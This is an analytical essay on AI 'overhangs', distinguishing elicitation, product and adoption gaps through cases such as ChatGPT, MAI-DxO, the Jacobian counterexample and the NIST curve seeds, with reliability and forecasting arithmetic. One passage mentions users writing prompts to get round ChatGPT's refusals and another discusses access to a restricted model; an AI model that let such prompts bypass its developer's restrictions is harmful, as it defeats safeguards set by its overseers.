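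Patel sees the labs' own spending as evidence that models are not about to learn on the job. The labs pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel, which he argues would be pointless if models could soon learn such things at work. He grants that it makes sense to train every copy of a model to use common tools, but says people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. He has tried for years to build AI tools for himself. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't coach it to improve as he could an employee, so he still hires people.

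Amodei replied that models already learn a good deal from what they read during a task. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and a coding agent gets to know an unfamiliar program just by reading it. He said few users of Claude Code complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that coding is unusual because the program contains most of what a newcomer needs to know.

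They may both be right. An experienced bookkeeper can write down that one supplier always rounds up. If nobody has given the model that note, the obstacle is a missing product or people's habits. But if the bookkeeper can't put the knowledge into words, or the model reads the notes and does no better, the model lacks the capability. Neither man offered a measurement of how much of an ordinary job falls into each category.

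In his crosspost, Patel gives another reason to expect models to earn less than their test results suggest. He argues that the best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, while all copies of a model are about equally good. A model that matched the median worker would therefore be worth less than the average wage implies. By the same reasoning, he expects an explosive effect once models match the best people.

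### Obstacles outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion, because many of the limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that earlier technology has already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so these tasks rarely hold a process up, while regulation and other outside constraints often do. In a field as competitive as law, faster work may just lead both sides to do more of it.

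Individuals can be slow to adopt a capability even when no regulator or committee stands in their way. Before GPT-5 began choosing the model for them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a "thinking" model on any given day. The ordinary model surely answered some of the other users' questions well. But use of thinking models rose so much after the switch that a lack of capability can't fully explain the earlier low use.

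Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt Claude Code many months later than start-ups, even though their developers can set it up just as easily. Large companies have to get it through legal, security and compliance reviews, and their leaders have to justify the cost and explain the plan to managers two levels down. Since both kinds of company are buying the same model in the same product, missing capability could explain the delay only if the large companies' work were harder for Claude. That is possible, because large companies tend to have old and sprawling software. Amodei also has a commercial reason to blame procurement rather than the model.

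The comparison with immigrants doesn't cover cases like these, because an immigrant can do a whole job. An AI that could do a bookkeeper's whole job, including phoning the foreman about a lost delivery note, could take over the job as it stands. If a program only matches invoices, somebody has to decide who photographs the notes, checks the doubtful matches and approves the payment.

The further an AI falls short of a complete worker, the more a firm has to reorganize to use it. So Patel and his critics can both be partly right about the same delay. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to the reorganization, and Patel attributes it to the shortcomings that made the reorganization necessary. If a firm would gain from reorganizing around the current model, the work the model could then do is part of the adoption overhang, even though a better model might make the reorganization unnecessary.

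### Capability and reliability

Reliability complicates the dispute because a model can be able to do a job and still fail at it most of the time. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, the job has 20 steps, and any mistake ruins it. If the mistakes are independent, the agent's chance of finishing correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that succeeds 36% of the time has an 89% chance of getting the job right at least once in five tries, so it will usually pass a capability test that counts only the best of five. But it has only a 0.6% chance of getting all five right. To finish 95% of jobs, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

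In real jobs, a mistake often doesn't make the whole job fail, because the agent can notice it and fix it. If the agent fixed half of its mistakes, it would finish 60% of jobs instead of 36%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from success. The current version of the paper, which was first released in February, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used GAIA, the test of general assistants that Starace also used, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

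Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse on reworded requests. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, but they still often failed tasks they had completed on another try.

This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because of how the team scores consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five attempts gets a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36. A model that improves from always failing to usually succeeding therefore becomes far more useful but gets a lower consistency score. The formula separates reliability from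 capability, as the team intended, but a nearly flat score doesn't mean that customers can't depend on new models more than on old ones. The study also covered only two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold.

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested leading models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contrasts failures on such questions with achievements like gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest. The test has 544 questions, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

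Simple arithmetic explains most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time if its mistakes are independent. The five best models also succeeded at least once on every family, so they had the capability throughout and lacked only reliability. Errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers and where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that it would be shocking for a leading model to miss, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday requests.

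The clearest way to decide whether unreliability is a gap in use or a limit of the model is to make the required success rate part of the task. Matching invoices for a bookkeeper who checks them is then a different task from matching them and paying the suppliers unsupervised. If no feasible prompt, scaffold or budget makes a model reliable enough for the unsupervised job, its unreliability is a limit of the model, and a firm that declines to use it for that job isn't contributing to an adoption overhang. If added checks would make it reliable enough, the model can do the job, but either no one has discovered those checks or no product includes them.

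A 95% success rate on 400 invoices leaves 20 wrong. If the program marks 40 as doubtful, including all 20 wrong ones, the bookkeeper only has to check those 40. If it can't tell which matches are wrong, the bookkeeper has to check all 400 or accept some mistaken payments. The ability to tell good answers from bad improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. They think human review helped coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. This also gives Patel's side a good explanation of why coding came first. Where work is hard to check, firms may be waiting for a more reliable model, and Anthropic's exposure chart doesn't show which firms are waiting and which are simply slow.

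### Testing the revenue premise

Patel's claim about revenue is the easiest part of his argument to check because it compares two sums of money. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its securities filing of 2 November 2026, which would be $68 billion a year at that rate. Amodei put the company's revenue at the beginning of 2026 at about $10 billion a year.

Patel offers several figures for comparison. In the essay, he mentions "trillions" of dollars in spending on tokens and tens of trillions in knowledge workers' wages. In the interview, he puts everyone's wages at more than $50 trillion. The table uses the lowest reasonable reading of each figure.

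| Yardstick, per year | How many times larger than Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2026 | How many times larger than its third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion in spending on tokens | 200 | 29 |
| $20 trillion in knowledge workers' wages | 2,000 | 290 |
| $50 trillion in all wages | 5,000 | 740 |

Four orders of magnitude was thus somewhat exaggerated even at the start of the year, and the gap between Anthropic's revenue and knowledge workers' wages is now closer to two and a half. Adding OpenAI and the other labs would narrow it further. But the premise still holds, because Anthropic takes in about $1 for every $290 that knowledge workers earn, even on a low estimate of their earnings. Customers are plainly not paying for AI as they would for a replacement for those workers.

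However, revenue is a poor guide to how much work the models can do, partly because of the fierce competition between labs that Patel's own essay expects to continue. Labs with similar models have to keep their prices down, so customers may pay much less for a piece of work than they would pay a person. If AI did a dollar's worth of work for five cents, $50 billion in revenue would correspond to $1 trillion of work. The five cents is invented, but nobody can convert revenue into work done without knowing the real figure.

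The amount of computing the labs have also limits their revenue. According to Amodei, a data center takes a year or two to build, and a company that orders enough for tenfold growth can go bankrupt if it grows only fivefold. In Fortune's account of the interview, he spends cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. He accepts the risk of more demand than the company can serve. Even a perfect digital employee couldn't bring in trillions in its first year without enough data centers to run it.

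The filing also shows that third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. This growth is faster than Patel seems to have expected. In December 2025 he predicted that by 2030 the labs would make significant progress on learning from experience and models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic alone has since reached a pace of $68 billion a year. Much of what was holding customers back at the end of 2025 went away within a year.

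The growth doesn't show what that was, because models, products and adoption all changed at once. Anthropic released better models, which is what Patel would look for. It also brought Claude Code's abilities to people who don't program, and large companies that began their security reviews in 2025 had time to finish them. Spending may also have grown faster than useful work, since agents use many more tokens than chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish deployment from diffusion, could add that a business can buy tokens without reorganizing.

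Patel takes the fact that AI isn't earning trillions of dollars as evidence that it lacks capabilities. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Since it hasn't, he concludes that his idea of AGI was too narrow. It is reasonable to learn from a failed expectation, but if every revenue shortfall counts as missing capability, no revenue figure could ever be evidence of an adoption overhang.

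### Observations that would separate the explanations

New firms offer the most promising test, because they have no old routines to replace. An accounting firm founded this year can photograph every document from the first day and hire only the people it needs. If old routines are the main obstacle to adoption, such firms should soon serve as many clients as established ones with far fewer staff, and begin to take their customers. If they end up hiring about as many people per client, the models probably can't do the work, or the law requires a person to do it. The comparison has to be within one trade, because start-ups cluster in software, where AI works best.

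Anthropic is a partial test, because its engineers use Claude heavily and don't need a procurement department's approval. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. If an organization with so few barriers to adoption got only that much, slow adoption can't have been the main limit on those models' value for this kind of work. Amodei's explanation is that the parts of the work AI hasn't sped up hold back the rest. His estimate is informal, and the models have improved since.

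A firm could also turn Byrnes's comparison into an experiment by giving the same job to a newly hired remote freelancer and an AI agent, with the same documents, permissions and access to colleagues who answer questions. If the freelancer succeeds and the agent fails, the agent lacks something the job needs. If both fail because nobody will grant them access to the accounts, the firm is the obstacle. Running the trial for six months would test Patel's claim about learning too. If he is right, the freelancer should improve much more than the agent.

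Some firms keep using an old version of a model after its developer releases a better one. If they continue to find new uses for the old version, in the same product and at the same price, they are closing an adoption overhang. If their use levels off and then jumps in the month they switch to the new version, before anyone has changed a procedure, the old model's capabilities were probably limiting their use.

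## Which gap the famous examples show

Nobody seems to have run most of these tests, but several well-known cases are documented in enough detail to classify. Each can be classified by the smallest change that would have brought the ability into use without changing the model. That change is fairly clear for ChatGPT. For two discoveries from 2026, one in mathematics and one in cryptography, the answer depends on whether an older model could have made them.

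### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's makers describe its release in November 2022 as a smaller advance in AI's abilities than many people remember. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that "the same basic models" had been on the company's API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs the team found before the release.

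OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 family that finished training early that year. Few outsiders could have known this, because OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5, as AIwire (2022) reported the following week. The public learned of the model and the product on the same day, so it was natural to give the model the credit.

Months before ChatGPT's release, a programmer with an API account could have used a closely related model to answer questions or draft a letter. Everyone else needed someone to build an interface for them, and OpenAI hadn't marketed any of the earlier versions to the public. On those facts, ChatGPT closed a product overhang.

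But OpenAI had also trained the model for conversation. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the data behind InstructGPT, an earlier version trained to follow instructions, into dialogues and mixed them with the new conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to push the model toward the kind they preferred.

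The trained model could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and object to a false premise. Schulman thought the model was quicker to infer what users wanted, and that they could get it by going back and forth with the model. Liam Fedus, who also helped build it, said the conversational data had a big positive effect. The training didn't achieve everything the team wanted. Leike told Heaven that a good assistant should ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, but OpenAI admitted at launch that the model usually guessed instead.

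Light further training counts as elicitation, and this training seems to have changed how the model behaved much more than what it knew. Schulman's remark about benchmarks partly supports that. But a benchmark made of separate questions can't test whether a model keeps track of a ten-message conversation, and that may be where ChatGPT was better.

Compared with what programmers could already use in early 2022, ChatGPT was mostly a new product. Dialogue training was the second most important change, and a stronger underlying model contributed little. A better model probably explains much more of the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which came out in 2020. People who say that ChatGPT's technology had been available for two years are treating GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as the same model.

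A remark by Fedus suggests that ChatGPT needed more than a chat window to succeed. He had thought the odds were against it because there had been so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot. Those chatbots also had chat windows, but they presumably ran on weaker models or on models without this kind of training. ChatGPT was also free during what OpenAI called its research preview, so price was not an obstacle.

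The makers' testimony is good evidence about where the model came from, but much weaker evidence about why people liked it. Leike said the team didn't understand what had made it spread. OpenAI could test this with a swap like the one described for Claude Code. It would put the InstructGPT model of early 2022 into the ChatGPT window, with a short prompt telling it to act as an assistant, and give people both versions without saying which is which. If people got nearly as much done with the older model, the product would explain almost all of ChatGPT's appeal. If they got half as much done, dialogue training would be the main cause, and ChatGPT would belong with the elicitation cases.

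### Microsoft's diagnosis system

MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a scaffold that Microsoft designed with physicians. It has a language model work through a medical case as a panel of doctors might. Nobody sells it to hospitals, so the fact that they don't use it isn't an adoption overhang. The comparison in which it beat doctors also mixes the scaffold's effect with what the models could already do.

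*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced MAI-DxO, turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises in which a doctor or a model had to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. The system raised the accuracy of ordinary commercial models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points and cut estimated medical costs by more than half compared with models working without it. It was about four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

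Microsoft followed this with a study in *Science* in October 2026, which its AI division described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. On very hard cases from the same journal, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, against 47% for the physicians.

The 11 points come from elicitation. Nobody changed the models' weights, and the same scaffold helped models from competing companies, so the gain didn't depend on a quirk of one model. The scaffold also doesn't seem to answer the questions itself, as the puzzle-solving programs written for GPT-5.4-mini did. Physicians put some of their method into it, such as considering what else could explain a symptom, but the models still had to identify the disease in each of the 304 cases.

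But 11 points is fairly small compared with the 47-point and 33-point leads over physicians. These figures come from different studies, so they can't be subtracted from one another. Still, a system that is right four times as often as the physicians would probably beat them even if its accuracy were 11 points lower. The models seem to have had most of the lead before Microsoft added anything.

Accuracy alone understates what the scaffold did, because a model can become more accurate by ordering every possible test. If the task is to reach the right diagnosis at an acceptable cost, a model that succeeds only by ordering everything can't yet do it, and a scaffold that halves the bill has brought out an ability that accuracy doesn't measure.

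MAI-DxO is a research system, and Microsoft doesn't appear to sell it to clinics. A clinical product would have to read patients' records, send orders through the hospital's software, and show a doctor why it suspects one disease over another. Until someone builds that, the scaffold's contribution is part of the product overhang. The models' own contribution is harder to classify, since a doctor can already open a general chatbot and describe a case to it. If the law and the hospital allow this but the doctor doesn't do it, the gap is an adoption overhang.

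Regulation can keep a diagnostic product from being built as well as keep hospitals from using it, because a company may decline to build something it can't sell without a regulator's approval. Hospitals would also have to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer, as pharmacies would for a wrong refill. Outsiders can't easily tell whether delays come from this kind of caution or from inertia.

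Some of the caution also helps test whether the capability exists. In a simulated case, anyone who asks for a finding immediately gets it in words. A real patient may forget to mention the important symptom or describe it badly, and a doctor may notice something that nobody asked about. The journal's cases are published, so a model may have read some of them in training, and they are much stranger than what most doctors see in a week. The model's lead over physicians was smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice.

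A trial with real patients would show which overhang this is, if any, by comparing three groups of doctors: one working as usual, one with a plain chatbot, and one with MAI-DxO. If the two groups with AI did equally well and both beat the first, doctors have mostly been neglecting a tool they already had. If only the MAI-DxO group did better, the main gap is the missing product. If neither did, the models lack something that a clinic needs, however well they do on written cases. Product overhang is the best classification for now, but it remains uncertain.

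### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample using Anthropic's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the answer.

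The conjecture concerns maps that take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it isn't zero at some point, the map is reversible nearby, meaning no two inputs close to that point give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

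Terence Tao (2026) writes out and checks the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map takes three numbers and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −0.25), (1, −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5) all give the output (−0.25, 0, 0).

So the map isn't reversible, and the conjecture fails in three dimensions and therefore in all higher dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open. Anyone can check the three values by hand.

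A blind search for the map would almost certainly have failed. For the determinant to be constant, many terms have to cancel, which Tao counts as 1,299 equations, and a general polynomial of the right degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians have since explained where the map comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic splits back into such a pair in three ways, which is why three inputs can share an output. The remaining steps cut down the set of pairs until it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that one particular cut works but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

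This result seems unlikely to be mainly a capability overhang, as some people call it, where the answer was already in the model and somebody only had to ask. The conjecture was notorious and takes one sentence to state, so people had very probably tried it on earlier models. If one of those models had returned a valid counterexample, its user could have confirmed it in minutes, and the news would have spread. No such news appeared, which suggests that Fable could do something its predecessors couldn't.

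It doesn't prove that, because failed attempts are weak evidence when success is rare. Suppose an older model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the map on each attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is then

0.999ⁿ

The chance that every attempt fails is about 90% with 100 attempts, but only about 5% with 3,000. Since a computer can check each candidate map almost instantly, a well-funded lab could run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. The older model would therefore have had the capability, even though nearly everyone who tried it would have failed to get a working map.

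How people asked may also have mattered. A week after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic published other research in which its model Mythos found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and Willison (2026) reposted some of the prompts. In one, the researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researcher had to insist repeatedly that the goal was a new attack worth publishing. If older models gave up on famous open problems in the same way, casual questions would not have revealed whatever ability those models had.

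A tester could use an older model whose training ended before July 2026, because it can't have read the answer. It would have to work without web access, and with as many tokens as Fable used. Asking for a counterexample reveals that one exists, so the tester could begin with "prove or disprove", then ask for a counterexample, then suggest looking at products of polynomials. If the old model succeeded at the first request, this would be a clear case of elicitation overhang. If it needed the last hint, much of the ability would have come from the hint. Without such a test, the counterexample looks more like a new capability, with elicitation playing some part.

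### The seeds behind the elliptic curves

Three months later, another Anthropic model solved a puzzle that older models may well have been able to solve. Websites and software often prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, and the most widely used curves come from an American standard published in 2000. Some of each curve's parameters derive from a "seed", a string of 160 bits. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had picked them to create a hidden weakness.

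The most popular explanation for the seeds was that they came from a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made them by scrambling a sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could find the sentence or otherwise explain the seeds. No one found the sentence, because the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock, as Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) confirms.

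*Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude worked this out in less than half an hour. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes the method. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the generators that came with C in the 1990s, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of one. When some of the standard's seeds were cut into 32-bit pieces, every piece started with a zero, which had a 1-in-5,810 chance of happening by accident. A common generator called lrand48 produces that pattern because it returns only 31 bits at a time.

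The seeds of the best-known curves kept fewer bits of each number, so Claude used lattice reduction, a standard technique, to recover the generator's internal state. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was a time. For the curve P-256, the time was in the early hours of 16 August 1997 (UTC), and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate the program tried. Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself and got the published seeds, but he couldn't explain why the original program had skipped some candidates that look just as good.

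None of these steps needed new mathematics. The generator and its weaknesses were well known and documented, and lattice reduction is a textbook method for attacking generators of this kind. People had lacked the right guess, and they had a good reason to believe the wrong one, because it came from somebody who had worked with Solinas or knew the story. Owen says that Anthropic employees had also looked for the sentence earlier.

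*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that this time an employee posed the problem without mentioning the passphrase theory. That omission may fully explain the success. If a 2025 model would have given the same answer to a prompt without the misleading theory, the ability was in the elicitation overhang until October 2026.

Some evidence against this is that the reward was on offer for three years, while models were improving rapidly, and nobody collected it with an older model. But Valsorda had repeated the Solinas story in the reward announcement, so anyone who pasted the announcement into a chatbot gave it the false lead along with the question. A model with web search would have found the story on its own.

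The test is easier to run here than for the Jacobian conjecture. It would involve giving an older public model and the internal one a programming environment without web access, then running each with and without the rumour in the prompt, perhaps twenty times each way. A run takes about half an hour, and a correct answer reproduces all 160 bits of a seed, so grading is unambiguous. If the old model succeeds only when the rumour is left out, the prompt made the difference. If the new model succeeds either way and the old one never does, this was a new capability. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and the model that solved the puzzle was unreleased, so outsiders can't try it. Elicitation overhang is the more likely classification, but only because every step was routine for an expert who had made the right guess.

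### Models held back on purpose

The cryptographic research done with persistent prompting came from a model most people weren't allowed to use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improves on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most common cipher. Neither affects systems in use. Green (2026) noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that Mythos was still unreleased at the time.

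These abilities weren't strictly part of the product overhang, because no engineering was missing. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, roughly 200 companies had been using Mythos until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered a shutdown. Anthropic restored its two most advanced models on 1 July, according to an October Lawfare article on the government's licensing of AI models. The abilities disappeared and came back within three weeks, and this didn't require any change to the models or the software around them.

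Anthropic's own restriction is even easier to isolate, because the company says in its November 2026 announcement that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If a security firm wants help with something that Fable refuses to do, the smallest change that would bring the ability into use is for Anthropic to approve the firm's application, which doesn't require anyone to discover a prompt, build a product or reorganize an office.

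A company might cite safety when it has other reasons to restrict a model. A very large model, for example, may be too expensive to serve to everyone, in which case the obstacle is price or a shortage of computing. That explanation doesn't fit the 5.2 models well, because Anthropic already serves the same underlying model to the public as Fable. Anthropic also chooses Mythos customers by their field of work, whereas a company that was only short of computing could raise the price. If Anthropic dropped the safeguards and customers still couldn't get useful security work out of the model, that would reveal a product overhang that the restriction had hidden. If approved organizations hardly used the model, that would reveal a hidden adoption overhang.

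Users sometimes bypass a restriction themselves. Agarwal told Heaven in 2023 that ChatGPT was good at refusing bad requests but that people could quite easily write prompts to get round this. Such a prompt reveals an elicitation overhang only if the developer didn't know about the forbidden ability either. If OpenAI already knew, the user has only got round its decision to restrict the model, even though the new prompt resembles elicitation in producing something the model wouldn't do before.

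Companies can also withhold a finding instead of a model. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*) reports that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted official warnings in December to switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Keeping a finding secret may give people time to prepare, but it gives less protection than withholding the model that made it. If a model already on sale could make the same discovery, an outsider might find it by chance with a good prompt. The ability would then be an elicitation overhang for everyone except the companies, which would know about it and have chosen not to disclose it.

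### The cases compared

Six of the eight cases in the table are mixed, meaning something besides the main cause also kept the ability out of use. The exceptions are chain-of-thought prompting, which only required adding a sentence to the prompt, and Mythos, which only required permission to use it. The last column gives the confidence in each main classification.

| Case | Main gap | Secondary gap or other cause | Confidence |
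|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Elicitation | None | High |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Product | Elicitation, through dialogue training | Medium |
| Claude Code, 2024 | Product | Missing capability, for whole programming jobs | Medium |
| MAI-DxO, 2025–26 | Product | Elicitation before the scaffold existed; some adoption | Low |
| Jacobian counterexample, 2026 | None; probably a new capability | Elicitation | Low |
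| Elliptic-curve seeds, 2026 | Elicitation | Possibly a new capability | Low |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | None; a deliberate decision | None | High |
| Factory electrification, 1880s–1920s | Adoption | Price, while the old factories still worked | High |

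## How each gap changes forecasts

Adding one sentence to a prompt closed a large elicitation gap at once, but factory owners took about four decades to make full use of electric motors. A forecaster who mentions only a "capability overhang" doesn't say whether to expect its effects next week or in the 2040s. Forecasts of economic growth depend on what typical firms do with AI, while forecasts of harm have to consider that a single skilled attacker or AI laboratory can cause it with abilities that nobody else uses.

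### How fast each gap closes

| Gap | What closes it | How long that takes | What outsiders can see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Somebody finds a better prompt, tool or budget | Minutes once somebody has the idea, but the idea may take years | Almost nothing |
| Product | A company builds an interface, connections and safeguards | Ten days for Claude Cowork, several months for Claude Code | A good deal, if programmers can already use the model |
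| Adoption | People learn the tool and organizations change their procedures | Months for a small clinic, decades for factories | Most of it, through surveys and payment records |

The elicitation gap closes in jumps whose timing nobody can predict. The elliptic-curve seeds puzzle had been open for years when Claude solved it in under half an hour. Forecasters can allow for such jumps by looking at how often new methods have produced large gains, but they can't predict which ability will appear next.

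Product gaps are easier to spot, because anyone who writes scripts for a model can notice that it does things no product offers. Outsiders can't do this with models that a company keeps to itself, so they may underestimate what people inside the company can already do, however carefully they study the public models.

### What closing one gap does to use

In the example of 100 tasks, the model can do 80, people know about 70, products offer 50 and people use 15. Use is therefore

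80 × (70/80) × (50/70) × (15/50) = 15

Closing a gap changes its fraction to 1. If the other fractions stay the same, the results are as follows.

| Change | Tasks in use |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| A better model that can do 90 tasks | About 17 |
| Elicitation gap closed | About 17 |
| Product gap closed | 21 |
| Adoption gap closed | 50 |
| All three gaps closed | 80 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a much better model may do little for the economy at first. The last stage, adoption, still limits the benefit of each new ability, because people use only 30% of what products offer.

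The fractions seldom stay fixed, however. Companies tend to build products for the tasks people want most, so the 20 tasks without a product are probably less popular than the 50 with one. If people adopted only a tenth of those 20, closing the product gap would raise the number of tasks in use to 17 rather than 21.

Elicitation can have the opposite effect. A technique that makes a model check its work might reveal ten new tasks it can do and also make it reliable enough at the old ones for cautious customers. If customers then used 40% of what products offered instead of 30%, their use would rise to about 23 tasks instead of 17.

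Doing more of one task can also create a backlog at the next. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report on a study of AI coding agents. The agents produced more code, but people had to review it, and the delay kept companies from finishing more software. A survey would show greater use of AI even though customers received no more software.

Counting tasks also gives them all equal weight. For an economic forecast, the 35 offered but unused tasks may well matter most. If one of the ten undiscovered tasks is breaking into a power company's network, it matters more to a security agency than the other 99.

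### How many months an elicitation gain is worth

METR rates models by their time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Suppose the horizon is h hours today and doubles every D months. It will reach some threshold of H hours after D × log₂(H/h) months. If better elicitation multiplies today's horizon by g, the wait becomes D × log₂(H/gh) months. The threshold therefore arrives earlier by

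D × log₂(g) months

Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The recent trend is faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two estimates of the current doubling time based on METR's data, 4 months from Kokotajlo and 4.5 months from Lifland.

| Gain in task length (g) | Months gained if horizons double every 4 months | Months gained if they double every 6.5 months |
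|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 4 | 6.5 |
| 4 times | 8 | 13 |
| 10 times | 13 | 22 |

The same discovery is worth fewer months when models improve quickly, because a better model would soon have reached that level anyway.

This formula can't use a gain in percentage points, so a tester has to measure the time horizon with both the old and new methods, then divide one result by the other. Even then, equal factors may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

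Today's horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's analysis in several ways, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 4-month doubling time, that would shift a forecast by almost five months, compared with four months for an elicitation method that doubles the horizon.

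The choice of threshold matters at least as much. Kokotajlo had assumed that a company would prefer losing all its human software engineers to losing its coding AI once the AI could do three-year tasks 80% of the time. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the threshold to one-year tasks. With steady 4-month doublings, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear at what time horizon a company would have this preference, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

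### Counting the same gain twice

METR's trend already includes some gains from better elicitation, so extending it and then adding a few months for elicitation could count those gains twice. For each new model, METR picks a suitable scaffold, tries it on practice tasks and fixes simple faults before the main test, so recent models benefit from recent scaffolds.

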